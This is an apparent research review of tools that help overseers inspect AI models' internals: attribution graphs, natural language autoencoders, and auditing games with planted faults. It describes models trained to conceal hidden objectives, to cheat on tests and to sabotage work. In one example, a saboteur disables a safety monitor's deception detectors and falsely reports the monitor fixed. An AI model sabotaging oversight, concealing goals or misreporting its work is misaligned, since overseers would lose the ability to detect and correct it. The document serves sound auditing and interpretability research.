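All four graphs show the same computation. A weak influence that an overseer would care about, such as a feature that represents being tested, could appear in the graph with 236 nodes but be missing from the one with 55. Keeping everything wouldn't solve this, because people struggle to follow links in large, dense diagrams.

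Analysts label the remaining features from their dashboards, and Ameisen and colleagues found human labels generally more reliable than automated ones. Analysts then merge related features by hand into *supernodes*, the boxes in the published diagrams. For example, three features in the DAG graph respond to "digital" in different contexts and capitalisations, and the team merged them because only the initial "D" mattered for this prompt.

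Some merging of features is hard to avoid. When the team wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", no single feature was active on all twelve. But the rule for merging changed with the team's question, and no automatic method they tried could replace their judgement. In a graph about which sport Michael Jordan plays, one box labelled with his name contains a feature that fires more strongly on the word "synergy" than on his name. A box's label describes the role the analyst thinks its features play in that answer, which may differ from what they usually respond to.

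The published, simplified diagram for "DAG" shows a path from each of the three words to its first letter and on to the answer. Such diagrams leave out parts that Ameisen and colleagues consider necessary but boring, such as features for "this is a math problem" when the model adds numbers. They deliberately did not measure how much of the model's behaviour the simplified diagrams explain.

The team tested the paths by changing the model's internal activity. For example, reversing the activity of the "Digital" or "Analytics" group weakened the features for saying "DA". These tests also involved choices, since the team usually changed whole groups of features and used the range of layers where the change had the largest effect. A broader check on pairs of features found a correlation of 0.72 between the influence a graph predicted and the effect of switching the first feature off. The predictions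 became much less accurate over many layers.

Researchers can automate some of the analyst's work with rules. In *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo used rules to group features by how they respond to a small set of test prompts. They checked the groups with 45,596 interventions that swapped one entity for another, and the groups had the predicted effects in all four subject areas. The rules make the grouping repeatable, but someone still has to choose the concepts to test, and the experiments covered only factual prompts on one small model.

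### Where the graphs go blank

Some of the limits Ameisen and colleagues describe affect the cases an overseer would want to examine. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for password-stealing software, disguising the request with scrambled spelling and capitals, and Claude refused. In the graph, almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so nobody could trace what had triggered the refusal. The transcoder probably worked badly because the text was unusual, and people who want to get around a model's safeguards have reason to write unusual text.

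Attribution graphs treat attention patterns as fixed, which leaves a different kind of gap. Claude answered a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended by choosing option B, 1945. The graph traces the answer to a feature that was active after "(B)", but doesn't show how the model identified B as correct. A reader unaware of this limit could mistake the short path for the whole explanation.

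The graphs also show only active features, although inactive ones can matter. Claude has "can't answer" features that are suppressed when it recognizes a familiar name. To understand why Claude invents a fact about someone, a reader needs to know why those features were inactive, but by default the graph leaves them out. The team found them by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin", a comparison that an overseer looking at a single graph doesn't have.

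A multi-laboratory review introduced by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath describes attribution graphs as "execution traces" of one prompt. A graph can show how a model added 57 and 39, or how it got from "Dallas" to "Austin", but not how it adds in general or how it stores facts. An overseer who finds no sign of deception in one graph has therefore learned little about whether the model deceives on other prompts.

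An experienced reader needs about two hours to check each prompt, according to an estimate from a Neuronpedia podcast. The review reports that users had generated more than 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia. At two hours each, reading them all would take one person about seven working years.

### When a second display corrected the labels

Ameisen and colleagues had a rare chance to check their own reading of dashboards when they studied arithmetic. They could plot the activity of each feature involved in adding two numbers below 100 across all 10,000 possible sums, with one number along each axis. On these plots, a feature for totals ending in 5 appears as diagonal stripes, and a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 appears as a grid of separate points.

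The plots showed that the team had made many mistakes when labelling features from example texts alone. They had labelled a "6 plus 9" feature as "ends in 5" because a total ending in 5 came next in the texts. They had also thought that some features responded only to certain numbers, when those numbers were just common in the dataset.

Here the display changed what experts noticed, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of format, because the plots contained results that the example texts did not. Overseers cannot run the same check on most features that interest them, because nobody can list every possible refusal or lie and arrange them in a square grid.

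### What users did and said

The studies of people using these displays are small. In one, 18 students spent about an hour with ELIA, a tool by Eidt and Feldhus that adds machine-written text to its displays. The study measured the students' understanding and opinions, not whether they could find faults.

Eidt and Feldhus found that prior experience did not significantly predict quiz scores (ρ = 0.30, p = .23), and they argue from this that the written explanations helped to close the gap between novices and experts. But with 18 people, the true relationship could range from slightly negative to strongly positive. Everyone had the explanations, so the study can't show what effect they had. Students also often relied on the facilitator for context, which may have helped them with the quiz. In the interviews, students said that some displays, including the main circuit graph, overwhelmed them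 with detail, but they praised a smaller view of part of the network.

ELIA also tells users whether it has verified each claim in its text, but this label can be weak evidence that a claim is true. In one example, the text says the word "of" ensured that the model understood the context and answered "Paris". ELIA marked this as verified because the word's average score of 0.15 was above a threshold of 0.08, which doesn't show that the word had that effect.

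Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026), in *From Attribution to Action*, interviewed eight machine learning researchers and engineers while they used SemanticLens, a tool for inspecting image models. The tool ranks a model's components by how much they contributed to a prediction, shows images that activate each one, and lets users turn components up or down. In one of the two tasks, words written across a picture had misled the model. In the other, replacing a man with a woman shifted the model's guess towards a lower-status job.

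Seven of the eight participants recognised the problem with the written words, and all eight recognised the gender bias. This comes closer to measuring detection than the ELIA study does, but the counts are weak evidence about the display, because participants saw the correct answer beside each case and the cause was often visible in the picture itself. The study focused on reasoning, trust and strategy. It had no comparison group and reports no false-alarm rate.

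All eight participants corrected the model's predictions in both tasks. One fixed the error involving the written words on the fourth attempt without recognising the problem or finding the component responsible. An experiment that scored only corrected predictions would have counted this as a success, but it could be a failure for an overseer, because the error would no longer be visible and its cause would still be unknown.

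The interviews also suggest how a display can influence what people investigate. Seven people tried turning suspicious components down, while only two tried turning helpful ones up. Labarta and colleagues think the ranking may have encouraged this, since it put the components behind the wrong answer at the top. Seven people valued the example images, but four found the written descriptions confusing. The clinicians in the X-ray experiment, by contrast, liked text best. Only one person correctly understood what the slider did to a component.

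Before people could change components, two of them strongly trusted the explanations because the explanations seemed plausible. Afterwards, six based their trust on how the model responded to their changes. That is a better reason for trust, but everyone used the tool in the same order, so practice may explain some of the shift.

Researchers would have had trouble designing experiments on the slider, the reading order or the accidental fix before someone had watched people work. Observation can reveal such problems, but it can't establish how common they are or whether the display causes them. To test the effect of reading order, researchers could mix wrong labels with correct ones, randomly assign people to read either the labels or the example texts first, and count how many wrong labels each group catches and how many correct ones it flags by mistake.

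## Accuracy tests of text descriptions of a model's internal state

Readers of dashboards and attribution graphs have to work out what the features mean. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) instead turns an activation into a few short paragraphs of prose. Anyone can read this prose, but an overseer still has to decide which sentences to believe.

### From an activation to text and back

An NLA consists of two models, both adapted from copies of the model under study. The describing model, or *verbalizer*, receives the activation in place of one word in a fixed prompt and writes a description of it. The rebuilding model, or *reconstructor*, sees only this description and tries to produce the original list of numbers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train the two together to minimise the loss

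$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(z)\rVert^2\,\right]$$

where *h* is the activation, *z* is the description and AR(*z*) is the reconstructor's output. The loss is the average squared distance between the original and rebuilt activations. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, which makes it more likely to write descriptions that lead to a close match.

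The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h}\rVert^2}$$

Here *h̄* is the average activation. Always guessing the average scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. If guessing the average gives an error of 1 and the description reduces it to 0.3, the score is 0.7. The NLAs in the paper reached 0.6 to 0.8.

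The score measures how well the reconstructor can recover an activation from the text, so a score of 0.7 does not mean that 70% of the sentences are true. Nothing in the loss formula requires the text to be true or even readable. If the verbalizer wrote "zebra" for every activation about Korean history, and the reconstructor learned to turn "zebra" back into such an activation, the loss would be low but the description would be useless. In some early runs, the text degenerated into gibberish while the score kept rising.

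The team prevented this by controlling where training started. Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and listed what a language model would have to be "thinking about" to predict the next words. Both halves of the NLA were first trained on these lists, which brought the score to about 0.3 or 0.4. In the main training, a penalty kept the verbalizer close to that style. The fluent, confident tone of the descriptions therefore comes from one model's guesses about another, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that these guesses introduce unknown biases.

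### How often the claims are wrong

Claims about the text a model was reading are the easiest to check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 split descriptions of Claude Opus 4.6's activations into separate claims and compare each with the text. False claims were common, and their rate stayed roughly flat throughout training. Claims about a text's theme were true more often than claims about names, quotations or other details.

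Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take their example of a false detail from a description of a passage on Korean historical records. According to the description, the passage mentioned the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, which they count as false but related to the topic. That is the Korean title of the Annals of the Joseon Dynasty, which appears under its English name in a passage printed elsewhere in the paper. If it is the same passage, the claim was correct and the grader, Haiku, was wrong. They say that Haiku miscategorises some claims.

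Two further tests looked for signs that a claim is true. The team described the last ten positions of each text and found that a claim from the final position was more likely to be true if it had also appeared at earlier ones. When they deleted claims one at a time, deleting a true claim usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the results were too noisy to show whether any particular claim was true. They advise reading for themes, giving more weight to claims that recur across positions, and checking statements about the text against the text itself.

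*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) measured how often descriptions from the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models make unsupported assertions. Another language model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, judged that the text before the activation contradicted or failed to support between 76% and 93% of the assertions. Yet when the same grader saw only the description, it could pick the true continuation of the text from ten candidates 97–99% of the time. The descriptions therefore conveyed very well what kind of text the model was reading, despite the many unsupported assertions.

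These percentages do not measure how often the descriptions are wrong about the model. If a model has planned a word but not yet written it, a correct report of the plan has no support in the preceding text and may count as a confabulation. A statement may also be true of the text but unrelated to what the model is computing.

Lek and colleagues also retrained NLAs on three open models and found that confabulation increased during training, whereas Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found that it stayed flat. The share of unsupported assertions, or of the text they took up, rose by up to 11 percentage points. Lek and colleagues also report correlations of 0.78 to 0.96 between the reconstruction score and a "confabulation index", but these are weaker evidence than they look, because the index includes writing defects as well as unsupported assertions and any two quantities that rise during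 training will be correlated. The two teams used different models and graders, which may explain the disagreement. Neither team found that more training made the claims more accurate.

Both teams found that the writing got worse as the descriptions became more informative. An overseer can therefore learn more from a clumsy description than from a polished one produced earlier in training.

### One description, claim by claim

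Fraser-Taliente and colleagues print a full description of the rhyming example, in which Claude Opus 4.6 has read "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and reached the line break. The description has five paragraphs. These are some of its claims:

| Claim | Comparison with the prompt |
|---|---|
| This is a short, playful verse | True |
| Someone grabs a carrot | True |
| There is a header, "Foolish poetry!" | There is no header |
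| Someone has asked for help with the rhymes | Nobody has |
| The carrot line is the second line | It is the first |
| The last word before the line break is "rabbit" | It is "it" |
| The verse will turn out to be about a rabbit | The next line does not exist yet |

An overseer following the reading advice would accept the verse and the carrot, ignore the header and the request for help, and treat the rabbit as a hypothesis. The rabbit appears in all five paragraphs, but these are not independent evidence, because the verbalizer writes them in order and may repeat the rabbit just because it has already mentioned it. Descriptions from neighbouring positions would be a better test, because the verbalizer writes each one separately.

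The claim that the last word is "rabbit" is false, but it may be the best clue in the description. One might expect this error if the model had already chosen "rabbit" as the rhyme and the verbalizer misreported that plan as text on the page. An overseer would lose this clue by deleting every false statement, or by discarding the whole description because of the invented header.

To test whether Opus was planning to end the couplet with "rabbit", the team edited the description, replacing "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". They used the reconstructor to turn both versions into activations, then added the difference between the two to Opus's own activation. When the added difference was large enough, Opus stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The method worked only about half the time, and some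 of the endings were garbled. Replacing Opus's activation with the one rebuilt from the edited text had no effect. The experiment supports the claim that Opus was planning to use "rabbit", but the description captured the plan imperfectly.

### Identifying an activation without explaining it

The rhyme was easy to test because the researchers could change the plan and check the next line. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a good reconstruction score gives no evidence about whether a text explanation of an activation is true. They imagine a description in two parts, one listing words that trigger the activation, such as "unfortunately", and the other giving its purpose, which is to break bad news gently.

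The first part may be all the reconstructor needs to find the right activation. If so, deleting the second part would not change the score. Replacing it with a false explanation, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would change the score only to the extent that the new words changed the rebuilt activation. Šekrst and Geld conclude that the score tests *sufficiency*, or whether the text has enough information to recover the activation, but not faithfulness.

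The deletion experiment supports this view. Removing a false claim related to the text harmed the reconstruction more than removing an unrelated one. Both claims were equally false, so the score must have depended on how closely they related to the text. But the experiment covered only claims about the input. Nobody has run it on claims about what a model intends, which are the ones at issue.

Šekrst and Geld's other main objection is to the advice to treat descriptions as hypotheses and check them by other means. An overseer can check a description of a planned rhyme, but there is no record of a model's hidden goal to compare with a description of it. Even when a check succeeds, the reason for the match may be unclear. NLA descriptions mention testing more often when a model is in fact being tested, but they point out that the activation might only represent artificial wording in the prompt.

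The objection is right about the score, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't use the score as proof, since they support each case study with another method. The objection doesn't show that the explanations are usually false. Identification can also be useful by itself, because an overseer who learns that a model is representing a grader during an ordinary task has a reason to investigate, even if the description is wrong about why the model is doing so. But descriptions often put both kinds of claim in one sentence without marking which has support, which makes them difficult for readers to assess.

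Šekrst and Geld therefore propose putting checkable and uncheckable claims in separate fields and marking untested explanations as hypotheses. They would also print the error rate for the checkable claims as a minimum for the uncheckable ones. Using it as a minimum assumes that claims about a model's reasoning are wrong at least as often as claims about its input, which nobody has shown. If graders count correct reports of a model's plans as unsupported, the printed rate could be too high.

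### Testing single claims

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested how much the reconstruction depends on particular claims by changing one claim at a time to a false alternative and checking whether the rebuilt activation got worse. In descriptions from the released NLA for Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, it got worse for only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims (1.6% to 4.2%, depending on how large a change counted).

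The true share is probably higher, because the test is insensitive. A related check detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. If the test misses specific claims at the same rate, the share would be about 6% to 15%, which is still low. The remaining claims could be true. A description may give the right year for a battle, but if a wrong year leads to an equally good reconstruction, the score is no evidence for the right one.

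Reconstruction of the activation from the text still worked after paraphrasing but failed when Dingeto masked the content words, which suggests that it depended mostly on the text's general meaning. Many of the text's details may not have been in the activation at all. *Probes*, simple statistical models used to extract information from the activation, recovered specific facts about a third as accurately as the general topic.

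Dingeto also found real cases of the "zebra" problem in small models trained on stories and marketplace scenes built from templates. In all five standard training runs, the two halves of the NLA developed private codes, meaning false wording that the reconstruction depended on. A separately trained reconstructor mostly could not use these codes. Changing a coded claim worsened the reconstruction in 53–89% of cases with the original reconstructor and 8–23% with the new one.

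It is unclear whether large NLAs do this too. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of it. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling the bullet points or translating the text into French lowered the score only slightly, which is good evidence against codes that rely on word order or odd phrasing. But a code made of false names or dates could survive translation, because a faithful translator would keep them.

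### Does the text come from the activation?

A verbalizer is a language model, so it could produce plausible descriptions by guessing what text surrounds an activation and elaborating on it. Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, provide the best evidence that it can do more than guess and elaborate. They fine-tuned three copies of each of four open models to hint at a secret word without saying it. The word was "moon" for one copy, "ship" for another and "snow" for the third. They then used the released natural language autoencoders (NLAs) that Anthropic had trained on the original models.

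All three copies received the same prompts, which contained none of the words. At those positions, between 12% and 25% of the descriptions named the secret word of the copy they came from, and at most 2.8% named the word of another copy. Since the text was identical, the difference must have come from the activations. The result depends little on an automated grader's judgement, because anyone can check whether a description contains the word "moon". However, the result does not show that the rest of a description is accurate.

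The same figures show that an overseer who reads too few descriptions could easily miss something. At least three-quarters of the descriptions at those positions did not name the secret word, so an overseer can conclude almost nothing from its absence in one description. Applying the recurrence rule strictly would also be a mistake, because it would reject a true claim that appears at only one position in five.

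Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' verbalizers write about 500 tokens (words or word fragments) for each activation, and they consider it impractical to describe every position in a transcript of more than about ten thousand tokens. Torrielli and colleagues generated 4.7 million descriptions to learn which positions are worth reading. On three of their four datasets, only 1.3% to 30% of the descriptions concerned the threat an auditor would be looking for. A simple rule based on the structure of the conversation, such as whether a position falls in the user's message or just before the reply, could select 5% of positions and keep about 96% of the success rate of reading them all. But they derived the rule from transcripts in which a grader had already marked the relevant descriptions, so an overseer who doesn't know what to look for could not build one the same way.

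In the fourth dataset, 68% to 86% of the descriptions counted as relevant. The prompts told the model to guard an access code against attackers, and even descriptions of the model calmly following this instruction counted as relevant, so the high rate is not evidence of good detection. A monitor that searched for such descriptions would raise an alarm nearly everywhere.

### Training for fewer false claims

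Lek and colleagues think part of the problem is that ordinary training doesn't reward some useful information. Suppose an activation could point north, south, east or west with equal probability. A correct description of it as "east or west" rules out half the possibilities, but doesn't help a reconstructor that has to make a single guess. If the reconstructor guesses east, it is exactly right half the time and as wrong as possible the other half, so its average squared error is 2, the same as with no description.

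Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a blurred copy of the activation as well as the description, and asks it to remove the blur. If the blurred copy points north-east, the words "east or west" now settle the matter. The verbalizer therefore earns a reward for narrowing down the possibilities even when it can't single one out. These are the results for the final versions:

| | Unsupported or contradicted assertions | Writing defects per description | Correct continuation picked |
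|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, standard | 83.7% | 1.63 | 97.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Flow-NLA | 71.9% | 0.99 | 96.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B, standard | 77.8% | 1.38 | 96.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B, Flow-NLA | 60.8% | 0.89 | 96.2% |
| Apertus 1.5 8B, standard | 81.3% | 1.50 | 96.0% |
| Apertus 1.5 8B, Flow-NLA | 72.8% | 0.75 | 95.4% |

The descriptions stayed about as informative and contained fewer unsupported assertions, but most assertions were still unsupported under both methods. Flow-NLA largely prevented confabulation from increasing during training but did little to reduce the confabulation present at the start. Lek and colleagues caution that other differences between the training runs may account for part of the improvement, and that the new reward doesn't guarantee faithfulness either.

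Dingeto changes the model under study instead of the NLA. The method, RECAP, also trains the model so that simple readers attached to its activations can predict certain chosen facts. On a small open model, Pythia-160M, this made the words stated in NLA descriptions true 44% of the time, up from 6%. It also made the descriptions easier to check with an independent probe. Given one true and one false claim, the probe scored the true one higher about 96% of the time, compared with 82% when the model was trained without RECAP.

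The probe also worked against a simulated adversary that replaced true words in a description with false ones while keeping the reconstruction score as high as possible. The adversary removed about 87% of the drop in score that the false words would otherwise have caused, so the score would have given an overseer little warning. The probe still scored true words above the false ones about 95% of the time, but on the untreated model it did no better than chance.

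However, someone has to choose the facts in advance and build them into training, and RECAP gave no advantage for words outside the chosen set. Choosing words that occur in a text is easier than listing every form deception might take. A fact can also be readable in an activation without affecting what the model does.

### What prose and charts make easy to notice

A chart of a probe's output can show how strong a signal is, how uncertain the estimate is, and how both compare with a normal case, but NLA prose shows none of this. It presents the rabbit, which helped predict the next line, in the same confident style as the invented header. The verbalizer's wording is also partly random, so a second description of the same activation may differ from the first, and a reader who sees only one can't tell by how much. Clinicians reading chest X-rays accepted more wrong advice when it came in fluent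 text, which is a reason to expect similar errors from readers of NLA prose.

Text descriptions are more useful than plots when overseers don't know what to measure. When an early version of Opus answered an English prompt in Russian, the descriptions had mentioned Russian long before the reply. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues doubt they would have thought to ask about this. After noticing it, they counted mentions of the eventual reply language throughout five transcripts with similar switches and plotted them beside mentions of other foreign languages, which stayed near zero. The comparison made it much less likely that the verbalizer was naming languages at random, which no single description could have shown.

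The paper also breaks one description into a table with a row for each claim. The columns show how specific the claim is, whether the grader thought it true, how often it recurred, and how much removing it worsened the reconstruction. The truth column would have to stay blank for a claim about the model's motives, which would be useful to an overseer because it shows that nobody has checked the claim.

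Tidying the prose instead can remove informative flaws. In an example from Lek and colleagues, the source text gives the real name behind a man's stage name. The description correctly conveys that the text is about someone's real name but gives three wrong names: Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell. Readers can tell without the source that these names can't all be right. Tidying would remove that warning, as it would with the contradictory figures for Brazil's population. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a model rewrite descriptions to remove contradictions, the reconstruction score fell substantially, so the rewriting also removed information.

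Language models did the grading in these accuracy tests, and none of the tests measured what human overseers noticed, so it is still unknown whether people would catch more false claims with a table than with prose. The results may apply better to AI overseers, since a language model answering questions from a description alone is doing a simple version of their job.

Overseers may come to depend more on tools that read activations. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* on 3 December that Anthropic's interpretability team is increasingly worried that people will catch fewer problems by reading what models write, because models do more of their thinking without writing it down. For example, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey therefore considers it more urgent to improve, test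 and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly. If such a monitor relies on NLA text, an invented claim wastes the time of whoever investigates it, but only another safeguard can catch misbehaviour that the text leaves out.

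## Audits of models with planted faults and before release

An *auditing game* measures whether NLA text helps people find a problem, which the accuracy tests of that text did not measure. One team trains a model with a fault, and auditors try to find it without knowing what it is. The first team knows the answer, so it can score the auditors' conclusions.

### Four human teams and one hidden objective

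Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran the best-known auditing game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Their target was a variant of Claude 3.5 Haiku that tried to please *reward models*, the systems that grade a model's answers during training. As Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe it, the target's training data included documents about an invented Oxford paper, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes and a dislike of advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the target to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal this. To win, an auditor has to find the motive behind all the odd behaviours, not just notice one of them, such as the use of chocolate.

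Three of the four teams won, all with access to the model's weights and training data. Between them they used sparse autoencoders, prompts designed to make the model reveal its motive, and searches of the data. The fourth team could only converse with the model, and lost. According to Anthropic, the interpretability tools that helped in earlier rounds did so by leading auditors to the training data responsible. Anyone who reads about the invented paper learns the motive, whatever display led them there, so the result is better evidence about access than about format. Because only one team lost, the difference could also be due to skill.

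More games with human auditors would be useful but are hard to run, because auditors who have learned the answer can't play again and there are few experts to recruit. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* therefore replaced them with AI agents, which can start afresh as often as researchers like. A single agent solved the game only 13% of the time, held back by a tendency to fixate on early hypotheses. The rate rose to 42% when many agents worked in parallel and their findings were combined. However, agents sometimes lose track during a long investigation in ways a person would not, so a tool that helps them may not help a human auditor.

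### NLA text in the same game

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 play the game with different sets of tools. Anthropic reports that agents without access to the training data found the motive 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. NLAs also raised the success rate of agents that could search all the training data. Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help agents with or without access to the data.

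A third group of agents could search only the data from the first stage of training, which contained the invented documents. Many searched for "reward model" and found the documents almost at once. The NLA did not improve this group's results. These agents did better than agents with all the data, which tended to assume the fault came from later training and searched there.

In a typical successful audit with an NLA, the agent got the target to put chocolate in a recipe and then read descriptions of the target's activations, some of which identified the behaviour as a known reward-model bias. Agents with the sparse autoencoder found a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for reward-model bias. Changing the format of that display would not have revealed the motive, because the display didn't contain it.

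The NLA had another advantage. It began as a copy of the target, so its weights had already been trained on the invented paper, while the sparse autoencoder had been trained only on generic data. The verbalizer might therefore have named the bias partly from what its weights had learned rather than from the activation. Auditors could test this with an NLA made from the model before the fault was planted. Torrielli and colleagues used this arrangement to find secret words. It is also more practical, since training a new verbalizer for every modified copy of a model would cost more than the audit.

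The rule for winning may also favour tools that write prose. A report wins if it establishes that the target knows about its biases as a documented phenomenon. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues extended an earlier grading rule to credit evidence from activations, which the old rule had undervalued. This change is reasonable, but a tool that writes sentences can supply the winning statement, whereas an auditor with a list of features has to compose it. NLAs did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours the agents found.

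### When a good tool doesn't help its user

One target model is not enough to compare tools. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 targets by planting each of 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B in four ways. The behaviours include flattery, secret loyalty to Russia's interests, and cheating on programming tests. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 could chat with the target in every condition and had one extra tool in most. It audited each target 16 times per condition.

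| Added to ordinary chat | Behaviour found |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Raw text completion, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Making the target write the user's turn, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Supplying the start of the target's reply, with prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of earlier test conversations | 30.9% |
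| Steering the target's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three techniques did not help until a helper wrote varied prompts, ran them in bulk and gave the agent all the results. In two-thirds of the runs that offered raw text completion without the helper, the agent never used it. Tools that read or changed activations helped on some models, but none did as well overall as the three techniques with the helper. On the models trained most strongly against confessing, the activation tools did slightly worse on average than chat alone.

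Sheshadri and colleagues call this a *tool-to-agent gap*, meaning that a tool can produce good evidence that the agent using it fails to turn into a finding. On the model that cheats on programming tests, the sparse autoencoder displayed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agents who saw them asked only general questions about puzzles and code. Another model becomes increasingly excitable over a conversation. The written summaries described this directly, but the agents mistook it for flattery.

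Summaries also changed what agents investigated. Agents who read them questioned the target only about a third as often, and half of these agents used their questions to test ideas from the summaries. In 41 of 64 runs, agents with summaries caught a model that defers to users, up from 17 with chat alone. But they caught a model that withholds information to protect animals in only 37 runs, down from 60.

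Two of the tools allow a rough comparison of formats. Both took activations from the same 50 prompts. One listed features from a sparse autoencoder, and the other was an *activation oracle*, a model trained to answer questions about activations in prose. The agent found one target's bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with the feature list and 14 with the oracle. The oracle was also among the strongest activation-based tools overall, while the feature list gave little benefit. But the tools read different layers and extracted different information, so the prose format may not explain the oracle's better results.

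These scores measure how often the agent found the planted fault, but not how often it reported faults that weren't there. The agent submitted ten guesses and needed only one to be correct, so nine wrong guesses didn't lower its score. Every target also had a planted fault. A tool could therefore have scored well by making agents suspect more faults, although this doesn't always work. Honesty steering made targets confess to faults they didn't have, and the agents wasted time on those.

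### Evidence that disappeared from the summary

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic and mixed them with two harmless ones. An automated agent tested all five in about 2,100 conversations, scored each conversation, averaged the scores and wrote an overall report. Bowman, who does this job in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to say which models were saboteurs.

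The agent's overall report and average scores exposed only one of the three. Bowman identified all five models correctly by reading the conversations with the highest scores for concerning behaviour. In one of these conversations, the model had to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing. It made the functions that detect deception return empty results, then said the monitor was fixed.

The agent almost always flagged the sabotage in its notes on individual conversations, but lost this evidence when it combined its findings across thousands of them. Suppose 20 conversations out of 2,000 score 10 for sabotage and the rest score 2. The average is 2.08, barely different from that of a harmless model, but a list sorted by score puts the 20 at the top. The harmless models in this game also misbehaved fairly often, which made a small rise in the average even harder to see.

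A sorted list and an average come from the same scores, so this is some of the best evidence from any audit that presentation affects what an overseer catches. It doesn't isolate the effect of format, because an average discards information and Bowman could read full conversations as well as scores. The evidence also comes from one person and three saboteurs that weren't trained to hide.

### Hidden knowledge, misleading hints and silent fabrication

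In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) broke auditing into smaller tasks with known answers. They used NLAs for Qwen3-8B, a small open model.

Bazzani and Mossing tested whether NLA text can reveal something that a model has worked out but can't report. They had Qwen guess the age of a blog's author, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's writer, after removing texts that gave the answer away. Qwen guessed either from the text itself or from NLA descriptions of its activations as it read the text. It did better with the descriptions under almost all of 32 wordings of the question.

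The activations come from the text, so they can't contain evidence about the writer that the text lacks. The descriptions made existing clues easier to use, as Larkin and Simon's drawing did for the pulley problem. But the benefit depends on the reader. Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen from the text alone, so a description can add less for it.

Bazzani and Mossing tested whether Opus could tell from NLA text when a misleading hint had caused Qwen to answer wrongly. They showed Qwen 30 multiple-choice questions with a black square beside the correct option, then one with the square beside a wrong option. If Qwen got the last question wrong, they removed the square and asked again to establish whether the square had misled it. Performance on this test stopped improving after the first fifth of the training, and no change to the NLA's design raised it.

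The difficulty may be that the question is about what the model would have done otherwise, which its activations may not record. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) contains many such questions. In one, renaming a function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" changes whether a model misstates the function's range. Bazzani and Mossing cite the paper's finding that NLAs and similar tools predicted the effects of such edits no better than the transcript alone. To find out whether a hint mattered, an overseer should remove it and run the model again, if possible.

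Bazzani and Mossing had Qwen look something up with a broken tool and kept the cases in which it invented a result without saying so. Some NLA descriptions of the invented passage contained phrases that revealed the fabrication, such as "mock license records". Only about 1% of descriptions of honest transcripts triggered the same flag. Averaging the activations over several positions before describing them made the fabrication easier to detect, until the average extended beyond the invented passage. Any averaging made secret words harder to detect, because they show up mostly at one position. An auditor who doesn't know how widely a signal is spread should therefore try more than one averaging width.

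Results improved on all the tests that Bazzani and Mossing tracked during the first 100 steps of training. Over the next 400, the descriptions got better at revealing secret words but worse at revealing a book's period or the method behind a maths answer. The reconstruction score rose throughout, so a developer who watched only that score would not have noticed the decline. Training may replace details that help an auditor with details that help rebuild the activation.

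Bazzani and Mossing also rewarded true claims and penalised false ones. Doing this throughout training made the text vague. One description had wrongly placed a Korean language event at Berkeley and Loyola. It became a description of an "academic event" involving "language or cultural participation", which contained fewer errors but gave an auditor less to follow up. Applying the reward only in a short final phase improved accuracy with little extra vagueness.

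### Agents that read attribution graphs

Attribution graphs take experts hours to analyse, so several teams have used language models to read them. In *Circuit Oracle*, Tan, Kabir and colleagues (2026) built a group of agents that answers plain-language questions, such as whether a prediction relies on irrelevant features. The agents follow links through the graph by calling software tools, so they don't have to trace the crossing lines that human readers struggle to follow. On three tasks (detecting irrelevant features, extracting secret words and bypassing a model's safeguards), the agents matched or beat methods that did not use the graph.

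This suggests that agents can get useful information from a graph. Tan and colleagues did not compare graphs with tables of the same links, so the result does not show that graphs suit agents better. The person who asked the question also receives prose, with its usual risks. An answer that cites the links it relies on would at least let that person check a few of them.

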